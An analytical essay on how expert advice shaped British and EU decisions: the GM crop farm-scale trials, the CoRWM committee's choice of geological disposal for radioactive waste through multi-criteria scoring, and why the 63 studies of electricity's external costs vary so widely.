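In January 2004 ACRE advised that GM beet and spring rape, grown as in the trials, would have adverse effects on weeds and probably on animals further up the food chain, such as farmland birds. It found no adverse effects from GM maize grown in the same way. ACRE added that different weed management might have different effects. SeedQuest's *Farm-scale evaluation results* (2004) reprints the advice.

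These were verdicts, and they depended on a definition of harm as well as on the counts. Farmers buy weedkiller to have fewer weeds, so Gilland has a point that whether the effect is good or bad depends on one's attitude. ACRE used the definition of harm in a European directive and compared each GM crop with the conventional crop farmers were growing at the time. Because the law had settled what counted as harm, the committee could answer the remaining question from the measurements.

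Before the results came out, Lawrence Woodward objected in *The Importance of GM Crops for UK Agriculture?* that the trials included no organic fields, so GM crops only had to beat a system already known to be bad for wildlife. The maize result had a more immediate weakness, because the EU was about to withdraw atrazine. According to BioCentury's *U.K. releases anti-GMO report* (2004), a committee of MPs called the comparison invalid and wanted no planting before new trials. That same morning, *Nature* published a further analysis, which concluded that losing atrazine would reduce the advantage of GM maize but not remove it. This answered the atrazine objection fairly well, but not Woodward's objection to the choice of comparison.

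On 9 March Beckett announced that Britain would oppose commercial growing of the beet and rape anywhere in the EU under the management used in the trials. Farmers could in principle grow the maize if they managed it as in the trials, or in another way that did no environmental harm, and if the companies holding the consent monitored weedkiller use on conventional maize and supplied new evidence by 2006. Three weeks later Bayer, which owned the approved variety, gave it up as "economically non viable" and blamed the government's constraints (Times Higher Education, 2004).

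### Whether the review or the trials moved policy

The government had said it would base its decision on more than the trial results. Eva Novotny argued in *Decision on Commercial Growing of GM Maize* (2004) that the trials were in the end the only basis for approving the maize, because the science review and economic study had found as many risks and uncertainties as benefits, and the public was opposed.

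She was largely right about the choice between crops. The panel's conclusions in July 2003 were compatible with approving all three crops, or none. Eight months later the government accepted one and rejected two, and only the trials had given grounds for treating them differently. The review did help Beckett to refuse a general ban, and its case-by-case approach helped justify the split decision. But ministers and regulators had favoured that approach before the panel met.

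The trials could give an answer because their question was narrow, the outcome was measurable, and the law defined harm. None of this was true of the wider dispute over GM crops. The question arose outside the ordinary approval process, when English Nature noticed an effect that nobody was assessing. A regulator that continued to examine only the plants would have had no reason to fund the £5.9 million experiment on weeds.

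Public concern mainly affected the conditions for growing GM crops. Beckett proposed a compulsory code of practice to keep GM and other crops apart, and said the GM industry would have to fund any compensation for farmers who lost money. If Bayer's explanation is accurate, these rules also affected the outcome. No farmer grew the approved maize commercially, so the result in British fields was the same as if the government had refused it.

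### Single safety opinions in the European Union

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which the EU founded in 2002, gives ministers something closer to a plain verdict. When a company applies to sell or grow a GM crop, EFSA's scientists assess it and the authority publishes an opinion, usually that the crop is as safe as its conventional counterpart for the proposed use. National governments can comment during the assessment, and they later vote on whether to authorise the crop.

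Even with EFSA's opinions, governments have almost always failed to reach the required majority for or against, which leaves the decision to the European Commission. The Commission has usually authorised imports for food and animal feed, but approval for cultivation has been harder to get. EFSA first gave a favourable opinion on an insect-resistant maize called 1507 in 2005, but when ministers discussed it in 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed it and five supported it. Several countries also banned MON 810, the one GM maize that European farmers grow, and kept their bans after EFSA found no scientific justification for them.

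In 2015 the EU changed the law so that a government could ban the growing of an authorised GM crop for reasons such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects. It could not use the opt-out to dispute EFSA's assessment of environmental risk. Within months 17 countries had opted out for their whole territory, as had Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the Belgian region of Wallonia. Many of the earlier objections were probably not about safety, though some governments may have opted out only because it was the easiest legal route. The change left EFSA responsible for judging the evidence and made elected governments accountable for bans based on other reasons.

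### What later evidence settled

The panel's conclusion on food has held up well. In 2016 a committee of 20 experts for the US National Academies reported on a two-year review of some 900 papers. The InterAcademy Partnership summarises the finding as no evidence that GM crops are unsafe to eat or harm the environment, which oversimplifies the environmental part. The committee found no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems, but it called the spread of weeds and insects that resist GM crops' defences a major agricultural problem. Opponents had raised resistant weeds in the 2004 debate in Parliament, so experience has supported them on that point.

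Evidence also narrowed the disagreement about escaped GM plants. Squire expected stray oilseed rape to survive for more than ten years without becoming a "superweed". *Long-Term Monitoring of Field Trial Sites with Genetically Modified Oilseed Rape* reports that GM rape persisted for 15 years at German trial sites but did not spread. This fits Squire's prediction, though it comes from a few sites in one country.

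Other disagreements from 2003 were about what people were entitled to. The government's biotechnology advisers agreed that organic farmers should have a stricter limit on GM contamination than the 0.9 per cent that triggered labelling, but could not agree on a number. Squire thought such limits were mostly a matter of choice and economics, because the traces did no harm, but an organic farmer who agreed with him could still lose customers.

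The same kind of disagreement now appears in the law on gene editing, which makes small changes to a plant's own DNA, often without adding genes from another species. England's Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023 loosened the rules for plants whose changes could have arisen through traditional breeding, and the detailed rules for plants took effect in November 2025. Shops do not have to label food from these plants as gene-edited. Scotland and Wales kept the older GM rules.

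In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and EU governments agreed to relax the rules for many gene-edited plants in a similar way. They required labels on the seed but not on the food, and kept the plants out of organic farming, though regulators would otherwise treat them much like conventional ones. They also excluded plants edited to tolerate weedkiller from the lighter rules, so crops like those Squire and colleagues tested would still need full assessment.

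## Choosing what to do with Britain's radioactive waste, 2003–06

Britain began producing radioactive waste in the 1940s and still has no permanent disposal site for the most dangerous part of it. A royal commission drew attention to the problem in 1976. Over the next two decades, protesters, trade unions and local councils stopped test drilling for high-level waste disposal, dumping at sea and a search for burial sites in eastern England. The nuclear industry's waste agency, Nirex, then proposed an underground laboratory near the Sellafield nuclear works in Cumbria, as a step towards burying waste there. After a long public inquiry, ministers refused permission in 1997, which left the country without a plan.

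In November 2003 the government appointed the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) to restart the search for a way to manage the waste. Ministers asked it to recommend "the option, or combination of options" that would protect people and the environment in the long term, and to do so in a way that inspired public confidence. These terms required a verdict, however widely CoRWM consulted, so a map of disagreement alone would not have met them.

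CoRWM's *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006) estimated that the waste would fill about 478,000 cubic metres once packaged, five times the volume of the Royal Albert Hall. High-level waste, the intensely radioactive residue from reprocessing used fuel, accounts for less than 0.3 per cent of that volume but half of the radioactivity.

### Fifteen options become four

The committee (CoRWM) had to start from a "blank sheet of paper", as it recalled in *Why Geological Disposal?* (2018). It listed 15 options, some of them far-fetched, and screened them between November 2004 and July 2005.

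| Options on the long list | What the committee did |
|---|---|
| Storage | Split it in two, dropped storage for ever and kept interim storage |
| Near-surface disposal | Kept it for short-lived waste only, and later for waste from dismantled reactors |
| Geological disposal | Kept it |
| Phased geological disposal | Kept it |
| Injecting liquid waste into rock; disposal at sea, under the seabed, in ice sheets, in subduction zones or in space; dilution and dispersal | Dropped all seven |
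| Partitioning and transmutation; burning in reactors; melting of metals; incineration | Set them aside as treatments, not complete solutions |

Geological disposal means burying waste 200 to 1,000 metres down in a purpose-built facility, with no intention of retrieving it after closure. Phased geological disposal leaves the facility open for up to 300 years after the waste goes in.

The members dropped options for reasons such as having no proof of concept, breaking a treaty or putting an unacceptable burden on future generations. They relied on 31 quickly written studies, many of which drew critical reviews. CoRWM's independent evaluator thought the studies "fairly basic" but adequate. Better studies would hardly have changed most of the results, since disposal at sea, for instance, was illegal regardless of the evidence. The members rejected eight options, seven of them unanimously. Two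 members dissented on the eighth, disposal under the seabed.

The decision on storage is more open to question. Some people want to store waste permanently where engineers can inspect and repair it, which they could not do in a sealed repository. The committee dropped this option before the detailed comparison, citing the burden on future generations and risks to security and health. It kept storage only as an interim stage of at most 300 years. That is defensible because few institutions have lasted so long, but it rests partly on a view of what people owe their descendants, and anyone with a different view found their preferred option missing from the scoring.

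### Why the committee chose a single ranking

CoRWM had tried mapping first. *Results from a Multi-Criteria Mapping Exercise with Members of CoRWM* (Burgess, Clark and colleagues, 2004) reported on interviews of the kind Stirling and Mayer had used for oilseed rape. That summer, *Citizens and specialists deliberate options* (Burgess, Chilvers and colleagues, 2004) applied Deliberative Mapping, the method of the Camden kidney study, to radioactive waste.

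The committee later borrowed several techniques from the trial, but it chose multi-criteria decision analysis as its main method. Its consultants favoured this method because its scores and weights are explicit, so anyone can check them and change them if new information arrives. Mapping has the same advantage, so a stronger reason was probably that the members had agreed early on to make their own judgements, not just collate and report other people's.

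Both methods calculate weighted totals in the same way, but in decision analysis the group settles on one set of scores and one set of weights, so the calculation produces one ranking.

### Scores and weights

The committee divided its four remaining options into 14 variants, such as stores above or below ground, at existing nuclear sites or in one central place. It judged them on 11 criteria, split into 27 sub-criteria. The security criterion, for example, covered theft, attacks before the waste was in place and attacks afterwards.

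In the first round of workshops, 69 specialists designed a scale from 1 to 9 for each sub-criterion, and in December 2005 they scored the variants and wrote down their reasons. The committee had invited the nuclear industry and environmental groups, but fewer campaigners came than it had hoped, particularly to the workshop on safety. It conceded that this may have made the scores look more settled than they were.

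According to Nuclear Engineering International, most options performed the same or nearly the same on most criteria, and none did consistently well or badly. The ranking therefore depended on the few criteria that separated the options, and on their weights.

Members of the public contributed to the weights through four citizens' panels of 12 to 16 people, a project with 1,305 school students in Bedfordshire, and 568 groups that met on their own with a discussion guide. The committee then set the weights itself at a public meeting in Brighton in March 2006. The right-hand column below shows the weights used in a later test to represent the concerns of environmental groups.

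| Headline criterion | Committee's weight (%) | Environmental groups' case (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety, first 300 years | 23.3 | 15.6 |
| Security | 23.3 | 15.6 |
| Burden on future generations | 16.0 | 10.7 |
| Flexibility | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| Worker safety | 7.7 | 5.2 |
| Environment | 7.1 | 15.6 |
| Implementability | 4.0 | 10.7 |
| Amenity (noise, views, transport, land) | 1.7 | 10.7 |
| Socio-economic factors | 0.9 | 0.6 |

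Weights here, as in multicriteria mapping, reflect the gap between options, so the 0.9 per cent for jobs and local business need not mean the committee dismissed them. Nobody yet knew where a store or repository would go, and the specialists found local effects hard to score without a site. Weighting by the gap also partly explains why the committee gave the environment only 7.1 per cent, although the discussion groups had put it first. Those groups had picked the criteria they thought most important, which is a different and easier task than weighting criteria by the gap between options.

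Two headline criteria are missing from the table. The committee left out cost because the estimates for each option ranged widely, while the options differed less than expected. It also left out public safety after the first 300 years, because the calculation could compare stores with repositories only over a period when both would be operating. The specialists assessed later safety separately and had high or very high confidence in disposal. Still, the ranking excluded the most disputed years of a repository's life, when radioactivity might seep back to the surface.

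### Testing the ranking

For high-level waste, phased geological disposal ranked first, followed closely by ordinary geological disposal, and all forms of storage ranked lower. Disposal did better mainly on short-term safety and on the burden left to future generations. Halving the weight of the burden criterion did not change the ranking. The scores on that criterion were disputed because they were based on the assumption that disposal removes a burden while storage passes one on. At least one member objected that a leaking repository would also be a burden.

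By varying the weights, the committee found that flexibility would need about 35 per cent of the total weight, instead of 16, before storage overtook geological disposal. An invented example shows how such a tipping point arises. Suppose storage scores 90 for flexibility and averages 45 on everything else, while disposal scores 25 and 80. If flexibility has weight w and the other criteria share the rest, the totals are:

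storage = 90w + 45(1 − w)

disposal = 25w + 80(1 − w)

At w = 0.16, disposal leads storage by about 71 to 52. The totals are equal when 65w = 35(1 − w), which gives w = 0.35. Someone who gives flexibility a weight of 40 per cent should therefore prefer storage, even if they accept every score.

The committee also tested the effect of cost by combining the highest estimates for disposal with the lowest for storage, and disposal still ranked above storage. It then built a "limiting case" for each of several sectors, including local government, regulators, learned societies and environmental groups. Each case used the most extreme scores and weights that people in that sector had proposed.

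The environmental groups' case was the least favourable to disposal. Besides changing the weights, the members lowered disposal's scores on future burden to match those of storage, and scored phased disposal no higher on flexibility than ordinary disposal. Geological disposal still ranked first, but underground stores at existing sites were extremely close behind, and phased disposal ranked below some kinds of storage.

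These tests make it hard to argue that the committee got its answer for high-level waste by picking convenient weights. But they could vary only what was in the calculation, which left out permanent storage and the distant future. The result was also much weaker for uranium, which is less hazardous and might be useful as fuel. Small changes in the weights for burden and flexibility would have put underground central storage first for uranium. The committee's 2018 account describes the choice of disposal as "both clear and robust" for all six types of waste, which overstates the uranium result.

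Dietz and Morton argue that explicit probabilities would have improved the committee's handling of uncertainty. In the committee's central comparison, between disposal and storage, most members preferred disposal because they feared that war, terrorism or social breakdown would leave stores unguarded within a few centuries, and they judged this a greater danger than a leaking repository. The committee could have calculated, as with the flood barrier, how probable social breakdown would have to be for disposal to be the safer choice, even though nobody has a firm basis for estimating its probability by 2300.

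### Judging the options whole

In April 2006 the members put the scores aside and said which options they preferred overall, a step they called the holistic assessment. For high-level waste, used fuel, intermediate-level waste and plutonium, a large majority favoured some form of geological disposal. A minority preferred storage because they doubted the long-term safety of repositories or wanted to leave future generations a choice. For uranium, fewer than half of the preferences were for disposal.

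The members then compared the two assessments. Both favoured disposal for most of the waste, but they differed in places. Flexibility seemed to matter more in discussion than its 16 per cent weight in the scoring, and some members liked deep boreholes for plutonium, although these had scored lower because the technology was immature.

They also disagreed about what the public wanted. In three separate exercises, 61, 61 and 58 per cent of people chose storage or phased disposal, which would allow the waste to be retrieved. In the same exercises, 60, 63 and 97 per cent chose some form of disposal, which meant burying it. People who chose phased disposal counted in both totals. One member took the figures as support for storage, while several others took them as support for burial. Citizens who discussed the question again later seemed to confirm that they wanted disposal.

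The final agreement came from a short "rough strategy" that one member presented at a private meeting that month, not from the scoring or the show of preferences. The strategy combined eventual burial with safe storage, further research and staged decisions. The committee then debated and amended it in public, clause by clause. The members took consensus to mean willingness to support the package, even if they did not agree on every point. All of them endorsed the draft on 27 April, though one recorded a "fundamental concern" that nobody had sufficiently demonstrated the long-term safety of disposal.

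The final report is close to a verdict with published dissent. It sets out at length the arguments for and against confidence in disposal, including one member's view that radiation might be far more harmful than the standard models assume. It doesn't name the dissenters on disposal, so readers can weigh their reasons but not their expertise. On one question, the committee mapped its disagreement. All the members preferred to close a repository early, but they couldn't agree whether to recommend this or let host communities consider keeping it open for centuries, so they published both arguments and made no recommendation.

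### What the package contained

The first of the 15 recommendations called geological disposal the best available approach "within the present state of knowledge". The second was for a programme of interim storage robust enough to cope if the repository opened late or not at all. Others covered research, regular chances to reconsider, and alternatives such as boreholes.

The committee's other recommendations mostly concerned how to find a site. Communities should volunteer, work as partners with the developer, receive funds to improve local well-being, and have the right to withdraw up to an agreed point. Elected bodies should ratify the key decisions, and an independent body should oversee the work. The committee wanted the government to adopt the whole package because many of the people it consulted had said their support would fall if ministers adopted only the parts they liked.

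CoRWM took no position on building new reactors and wanted a separate public process for their waste, partly because of how much there could be. Ten new reactors would add 31,900 cubic metres of used fuel to the 8,150 already expected, and in a scenario that also kept existing stations running longer, total radioactivity could be up to five times as high. The members also thought that choosing to create waste was ethically different from dealing with waste that already exists.

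### Critics of the committee

Scientists complained early on that CoRWM had too little expertise. The House of Lords science committee examined CoRWM's first year in *Radioactive Waste Management* and, as Nuclear Engineering International reported, had "no confidence" in the members' technical ability to understand the science. The Royal Society urged CoRWM to engage scientists more effectively and wanted any successor to have a much stronger scientific capacity. CoRWM answered much of the criticism by bringing in more outside specialists, nearly 200 by the end of the scoring, and holding meetings with learned societies on the safety of disposal. The Royal Society's *CoRWM* (2006) welcomed the draft recommendation of geological disposal but asked for a more detailed scientific rationale.

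David Ball, a professor of risk management, resigned from the committee. According to The Engineer's *Wasted words?*, Ball was scathing about the time it spent on "flaky" ideas, such as firing waste at the sun, before arriving at the "bleeding obvious". Ball was right that the answer was predictable, because every country that had made a firm decision had chosen geological disposal. But Nirex had started with that answer and failed. The government had said it must show that it had considered all the options, and people who distrust an industry are unlikely to accept a shortlist without seeing what was left off it.

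Environmental groups supported many parts of the package but mostly opposed burial as the goal. *Bury it deep under the carpet* (bex, 2006), published on Greenpeace's website, called burial "deep dumping". The committee feared that supporters of nuclear power would treat its report as approval for new reactors. Later events partly justified that fear. By 2018 the government had not asked CoRWM for specific advice on how waste from new reactors would affect the overall task. According to nuclear-news' *Special investigation* (2026), the state-owned National Wealth Fund did not consider long-term waste disposal when it decided to provide £36.6 billion in debt finance for the Sizewell C power station.

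*Nuclear risk management on stage* describes the recommendations as "remarkably well-received". It was written by analysts who worked on the scoring, so they are not neutral, but the official response supports their account. In October 2006 ministers accepted geological disposal, together with safe interim storage (IEMA, 2006). A new Scottish government rejected deep disposal in 2007, ending the countrywide agreement, and later adopted a policy of keeping waste near the surface, close to where it arises.

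### From a method to a site

CoRWM had asked which method was best for Britain as a whole. It had left several questions about sites for later, including what counts as a "community" and who has the right to withdraw. Those questions decided the outcome in January 2013, when two borough councils in west Cumbria, Copeland and Allerdale, voted to continue the search for a site but Cumbria County Council voted against. The government had promised to proceed only if both levels of local government agreed, and no other area had volunteered, so the search ended.

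The county council's objections included doubts about the local geology and the lack of a legal right to withdraw. Neither contradicted CoRWM's finding that burial was the best method in general. Earth scientists had told the committee they were highly confident in geological disposal but could not vouch for any particular site without investigating it in detail.

Officials took some of the unanswered questions to the public before the government restarted the search for a site in 2018. The *GDF public dialogue final report* describes two workshops, each with 27 people, on how to represent a community, test its support and let it withdraw. The rules for the new search require a test of public support before a site goes ahead.

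The considerations given the least weight in 2006 later became some of the most important locally. In Lincolnshire, the developer, Nuclear Waste Services, shifted its attention from a former gas terminal to farmland. CoRWM's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) describes the "considerable dismay" that followed. East Lindsey District Council withdrew, and the county council later followed, partly for the same reason and partly because of politics and other projects in the area. In Cumbria, residents worried about a prison that is a major local employer. The low weights were reasonable for comparing methods without a site in mind, but they were no guide to what people near a proposed site would care about.

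CoRWM also found that local people experienced the new partnerships as top-down and driven by the government, although partnership had been one of CoRWM's own main recommendations. In July 2026 environmental groups left the South Copeland partnership (Cavanagh, 2026, *Cumbrian environmental groups quit GDF nuclear waste talks*).

Mid and South Copeland are now the only areas left in the search. By June 2026 Nuclear Waste Services had come to focus mainly on rock off the coast and had asked the energy secretary to decide on more detailed investigations, according to nuclear-news' *Protest to be held at Calderbridge nuclear waste meeting* (2026). A repository there would lie under the seabed. It would differ legally from a similar-sounding option the committee rejected in 2005 because workers would reach it by tunnel from land, which the treaties against dumping at sea do not forbid.

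*What next for UK's nuclear waste disposal plans?* (Cooper, 2026) cites a report by MPs saying that the repository could open in the 2050s and cost between £20 billion and £53 billion in 2017–18 prices. In 2025 the government's infrastructure authority gave the programme a red rating, meaning successful delivery appeared unachievable. The rating concerns the management of the project, not whether buried waste would be safe.

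*Uncertainty over West Cumbria nuclear waste plan continues* (Cavanagh, 2026) reports that putting the existing waste underground could take until 2150. Existing stores have a design life of 50 to 100 years, so some waste will probably outlast the building it is in. The committee's recommendation on interim storage allowed for such a delay and applies even if Copeland refuses the repository.

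## Sixty-three studies of what energy sources cost society

CoRWM left open whether Britain should build new reactors. The answer depends partly on how nuclear power compares with other sources of electricity. Since the early 1980s, economists have tried to compare them by putting a money value on the harm each source does. The owner of a coal plant pays for coal, wages and machinery but not for the asthma of people who live downwind, so the price of its electricity excludes that harm. Economists call such harm an external cost. In theory, a government that knew the external cost of each source could add it to the price as a tax.

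The 63 studies that Stirling cites in *Keep it complex* are of this kind. The figures in many of them are available, so we can check how much of their variation reflects disagreement.

### How economists estimate an external cost

Economists have several methods, and the one that became standard in the 1990s follows pollution from the power station to the people it harms. Sundqvist and Soderholm (2002), in *Valuing the Environmental Impacts of Electricity Generation*, describe the steps:

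1. Estimate what the plant emits for each unit of electricity.
2. Model how the emissions spread, and how much they raise pollution in each place.
3. Use medical and ecological research to calculate the extra deaths, illnesses and damage to crops.
4. Multiply each effect by a money value, add up the results and divide by the electricity produced.

The money value of a life usually comes from what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $30 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $3 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that figure the value of a statistical life.

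An invented example shows how much the answer depends on such choices. Analysts comparing a gas-fired plant with a nuclear reactor agree on the following facts. For every terawatt-hour of electricity (a billion kilowatt-hours), air pollution from the gas plant kills four people this year, all old and ill, who each lose six months of life. The reactor's waste will kill ten people a century from now, who will each lose 40 years. The reactor also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident that would cost $100 billion in abandoned land and property.

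One analyst values every life at $3 million, discounts future harm at 3 per cent a year, and counts the accident at its expected cost. On these choices, the gas plant's four deaths cost $12 million, or 1.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. Discounting over 100 years divides the cost of the reactor's ten future deaths by 1.03¹⁰⁰, or about 19, which leaves $1.6 million. The accident adds $100 billion ÷ 100,000, or $1 million, which brings the reactor's total to $2.6 million, or 0.26 cents per kilowatt-hour. Each of the other analysts changes one choice.

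| What the analyst changes | Gas plant (cents per kWh) | Reactor (cents per kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 | 0.26 |
| Values each lost year of life at $100,000, instead of each life at $3 million | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Does not discount future deaths | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Multiplies the cost of the accident by 20, because people dread disasters | 1.2 | 2.2 |

Any one of the three changes makes the reactor look worse than the gas plant, although the facts are the same in every row.

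Real analysts have faced the same choices. ExternE, a large research project funded by the European Commission, valued lives in its 1995 report but lost years of life in its 1999 national studies. The change cut the value of some deaths by a factor of up to 100. In the 1999 studies, the middle estimate of global warming damage was 4.32 cents per kilowatt-hour at a 1 per cent discount rate and 1.73 cents at 3 per cent.

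### How widely the 63 studies vary

Stirling described the 63 studies as peer-reviewed, but they are evidently the ones collected by Sundqvist and Soderholm, whose reference list also includes consultants' reports and conference papers. The table gives the range for each energy source in US cents per kilowatt-hour, at 1998 prices.

| Source | Number of estimates | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
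| Coal | 36 | 0.004 | 6.38 | 67.72 |
| Oil | 20 | 0.03 | 9.11 | 39.93 |
| Gas | 31 | 0.003 | 2.62 | 13.22 |
| Nuclear | 21 | 0.0003 | 0.81 | 64.45 |
| Hydropower | 16 | 0 | 0.32 | 26.26 |
| Wind | 18 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Solar | 11 | 0 | 0.76 | 2.20 |
| Biomass | 22 | 0 | 2.68 | 22.09 |

The highest estimate for coal is about 17,000 times the lowest, and the highest for nuclear power is over 200,000 times the lowest. At the time, electricity from the cheapest new plants cost between 2.5 and 7 cents to produce. Depending on the study, the harm from coal was either too small to matter or about ten times the cost of the electricity.

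Stirling's complaint was that many of the individual studies gave narrow ranges. Two 1991 studies of coal are examples. Friedrich and Kallenbach estimated 0.36 to 0.86 cents for Germany, and Ottinger and colleagues estimated 3.62 to 8.86 cents for the United States. The top of each range is only about two and a half times the bottom, yet the two ranges are far apart. The complaint does not fit all the studies. ExternE's 1999 estimate for Belgian coal ran from 3.22 to 67.72 cents, and Sundqvist and Soderholm point out that wide ranges are common within single studies.

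Stirling's conclusion that the studies could justify almost any ranking is harder to defend than that of an earlier survey, *Limits to the value of external costs* (1997), which was only that the results yielded "a variety of rank orderings". A reader can make wind power look 220 times as harmful as coal by comparing the table's highest figure for wind, 0.88 cents, with its lowest for coal, 0.004 cents. But the studies covered different plants in different countries, so this comparison doesn't show that any researcher thought wind was worse than coal.

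### Why the estimates differ

Some of the largest differences between estimates come from location. In the 1990s the research institute Resources for the Future and Oak Ridge National Laboratory studied the same kind of new coal plant at two American sites, one in Tennessee and one in New Mexico. They estimated about 62 times as much damage at the Tennessee site. Burtraw, Krupnick and Sampson (2012), in *The True Cost of Electric Power*, explain that about 870,000 people lived within 50 miles of the Tennessee site, compared with 98,000 in New Mexico, and that the coal was dirtier. The same team produced both figures with the same method, so a chart that shows them as the two ends of a range is not showing disagreement.

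Power plants also became cleaner. Researchers in the late 1980s and early 1990s assumed higher emissions than researchers did in the mid-1990s, and they found more damage. The earlier figures may have been right for the plants of the time, but they are of little use to someone choosing a new plant.

The studies also differed in what they measured. Of eight coal studies that Sundqvist and Soderholm compare, four covered only the power station, while the others also covered stages such as mining and transport. Some hydropower researchers counted lost recreation and others left it out, and a Norwegian team included reindeer herding. In 2010 the US National Academies put money values on the damage from coal and gas, but for nuclear, wind, solar and biomass they only summarised effects others had reported. In a thesis, *Electricity externality studies* (2000), Sundqvist concluded that differences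 in scope make it hard to compare studies reliably, and that location explains only part of the disparity.

Some estimates were poor. A number of researchers used the cost of controlling pollution as a proxy for the damage it does, rather than tracing the damage itself, on the theory that legislators set limits where the cost of control equals the harm. One American team put the cost of sulphur dioxide at $1,500 to $2,000 a ton, the price of fitting equipment to remove it from chimneys. Power companies then found cheaper solutions, such as burning low-sulphur coal, and for most of 1992 to 1997 a permit to emit a ton cost between $100 and $200. The method also gives carbon dioxide a cost of zero wherever no law limits it.

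Sundqvist tested several of these explanations statistically, estimating the effect of each feature of a study while holding the others constant. He later published the work as *What causes the disparity of electricity externality estimates?* (2004). Researchers who used control costs were less likely to report a low figure than those who traced pollution from a particular plant. So were researchers who worked "top-down", dividing a country's total damage among the sources. Top-down studies probably attribute to big power stations some of the damage from small sources that are harder to identify. Studies of the whole fuel cycle gave higher figures than studies of generation alone. Whether researchers counted carbon dioxide also made a significant difference.

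A smaller comparison supports the same explanation. In 1996 Krupnick and Burtraw compared three of the most careful studies, including the first ExternE report, and found their results consistent after adjusting for differences between the sites. Both had done this kind of research themselves, so they had some interest in finding it consistent. Still, that agreement is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole field is a matter of opinion.

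### Which rankings survive

The fairest way to rank two energy sources is to compare them within the same study, where the place, date and method are usually similar for both. The ecologists who tested GM crops split each field in two for the same reason. Sundqvist and Soderholm give figures from about forty of the studies, counting ExternE's national studies separately, which is enough to try such comparisons.

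Eighteen of these assessments cover both coal and gas. The highest figure for coal is above the highest for gas in all 18, and the lowest for coal is above the lowest for gas in all but Spain's. Ten assessments cover both coal and wind. In nine of them, the lowest figure for coal is above the highest for wind, and in the tenth, coal is higher at both ends of the range. None of these ten supports wind being worse than coal, although the chart of 63 studies makes it look as if experts disagree about this.

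The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because ExternE produced eight of the 18 comparisons between coal and gas with much the same method. Different teams can also leave out the same harm, and comparing sources within each study will not reveal the omission. A team led by Rowe considered more than 300 possible impacts of power plants in New York State, and gave a value of zero even to those for which it lacked data. Burtraw and colleagues object that some of these impacts could be large.

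Sundqvist's statistics also support a rough order of external costs. Coal and oil have the highest costs, wind, solar and hydropower tend to have the lowest, and biomass is well above the other renewables. Sundqvist and Soderholm report that this order remained after they adjusted for method, national income and whether a study covered the whole fuel cycle.

It does not hold everywhere. ExternE's Swedish study put hydropower at 7.83 to 18.54 cents and coal at 0.84 to 16.93. Burtraw and colleagues rank coal as more damaging than oil, but oil has the higher median in the 63 studies. They also find that biomass does about as much damage as coal or oil if researchers ignore climate change, but compares more favourably if they include it. This difference comes from what researchers counted, so a reader who knows whether a study included climate change can make sense of its result.

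The real conflicts in the rankings are over nuclear power. Twelve of the assessments cover both coal and nuclear power. In nine of them, coal does more harm at both ends of the range. Two have overlapping ranges that give no clear order, and in one, by Schuman and Cavanagh (1982), nuclear power does more harm. In 1988 the German economist Olav Hohmeyer also estimated that nuclear power does more harm than fossil fuels as a group. All the nuclear estimates above 5 cents in these assessments come from Schuman and Cavanagh or from Hohmeyer's 1988 and 1992 studies.

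An analyst who averaged the studies to reach a verdict could make either nuclear power or gas look worse by choosing the mean or the median. The mean is 7.12 cents for the 21 nuclear estimates and 4.61 for gas, which makes nuclear look worse. The medians give the opposite order, 0.81 for nuclear and 2.62 for gas, because a few very high estimates raise the mean much more than the median.

Later researchers have had far more studies to combine. *The hidden costs of energy and mobility* (Sovacool, Kim and Yang, 2021) drew on 704 estimates from 139 studies and put the external costs of the world's electricity at $11.6 trillion a year. Vowles (2021), in *The hidden $25 trillion cost of the planet's energy and transport systems*, reports that the external costs of electricity and transport together came to 28.7 per cent of world economic output, and that coal should cost more than twice its current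 price, which again counts against coal. But these totals can seem more precise than they are, because they combine estimates made for different places and with different methods, and adding more studies does not remove those differences.

### Deaths per unit of electricity

Counting deaths avoids putting a price on them. Our World in Data's *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026) gives about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, 18 for oil and 3 for gas. Wind, nuclear and solar power each cause fewer than 0.1.

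The figures for fossil fuels come from a 2007 study, those for wind and solar power come from a database of accidents, and Our World in Data made its own estimate for nuclear power. Because the methods differ, it would be foolish to rank nuclear power against wind on a difference of a hundredth of a death. But the figure for coal is several hundred times the figure for wind, and the choice of method can't easily explain a gap that large.

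The figure for coal is probably too low for much of the world. Our World in Data notes that its fossil-fuel rates assume modern European plants with pollution controls and rely on older models of how air pollution affects health. *Nuclear Energy* also compares only short-term health risks, not the long-term effects of climate change, which would count further against coal.

An older comparison gives a similar ranking. In *Economic Analysis of Various Options of Electricity Generation*, Starfelt and Wikdahl converted ExternE's data into deaths per terawatt-hour and found that coal, lignite and oil posed greater health risks than other sources across the EU countries they examined. Their reliance on ExternE's data means they don't independently confirm its results, but they show that coal ranks poorly in that data whatever monetary value is placed on a life.

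Counting deaths still involves a choice of values, because it weights every death equally. In the invented example, the reactor would look worse than the gas plant, with ten deaths against four, even though the ten are a century away. Someone who thinks losing 40 years is worse than losing six months would want an even wider gap. A count of deaths also leaves out illness, abandoned land and damage to rivers, which matter a great deal in disputes over nuclear power and hydropower.

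### Sorting the differences before mapping them

A map that gave all 63 studies equal weight would exaggerate the disagreement about coal. Golinelli reports in *Keep it complex?* that researchers at the Grantham Centre in Sheffield raised a similar worry when they discussed Stirling's article. They asked how advisers should decide which opinions to include, and whether an official report that gave space to a few scientists' doubts about vaccines might encourage people to take serious risks. They also feared that interest groups would take advantage of this to promote pseudo-scientific arguments.

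A chart of ranges leaves out the conditions behind each figure, so it is not yet a map in Stirling's sense. Mapping the 63 studies properly would first require finding out why their figures differ, and only some of those reasons belong on a map of disagreement.

| Reason two estimates differ | Example | What to do with the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Coal plants in Tennessee and New Mexico | Label each figure with its site |
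| Date | Dirtier plants in the 1980s | Update the figure or drop it |
| Question | Power station alone, or mining and transport too | Recalculate for the same scope |
| Error | Sulphur dioxide at ten times its real control cost | Correct it |
| Gaps in knowledge | Damage from a ton of carbon dioxide | Show the range and the reason for it |
| Values | Discount rate, lives or years of life | Show the result under each choice |

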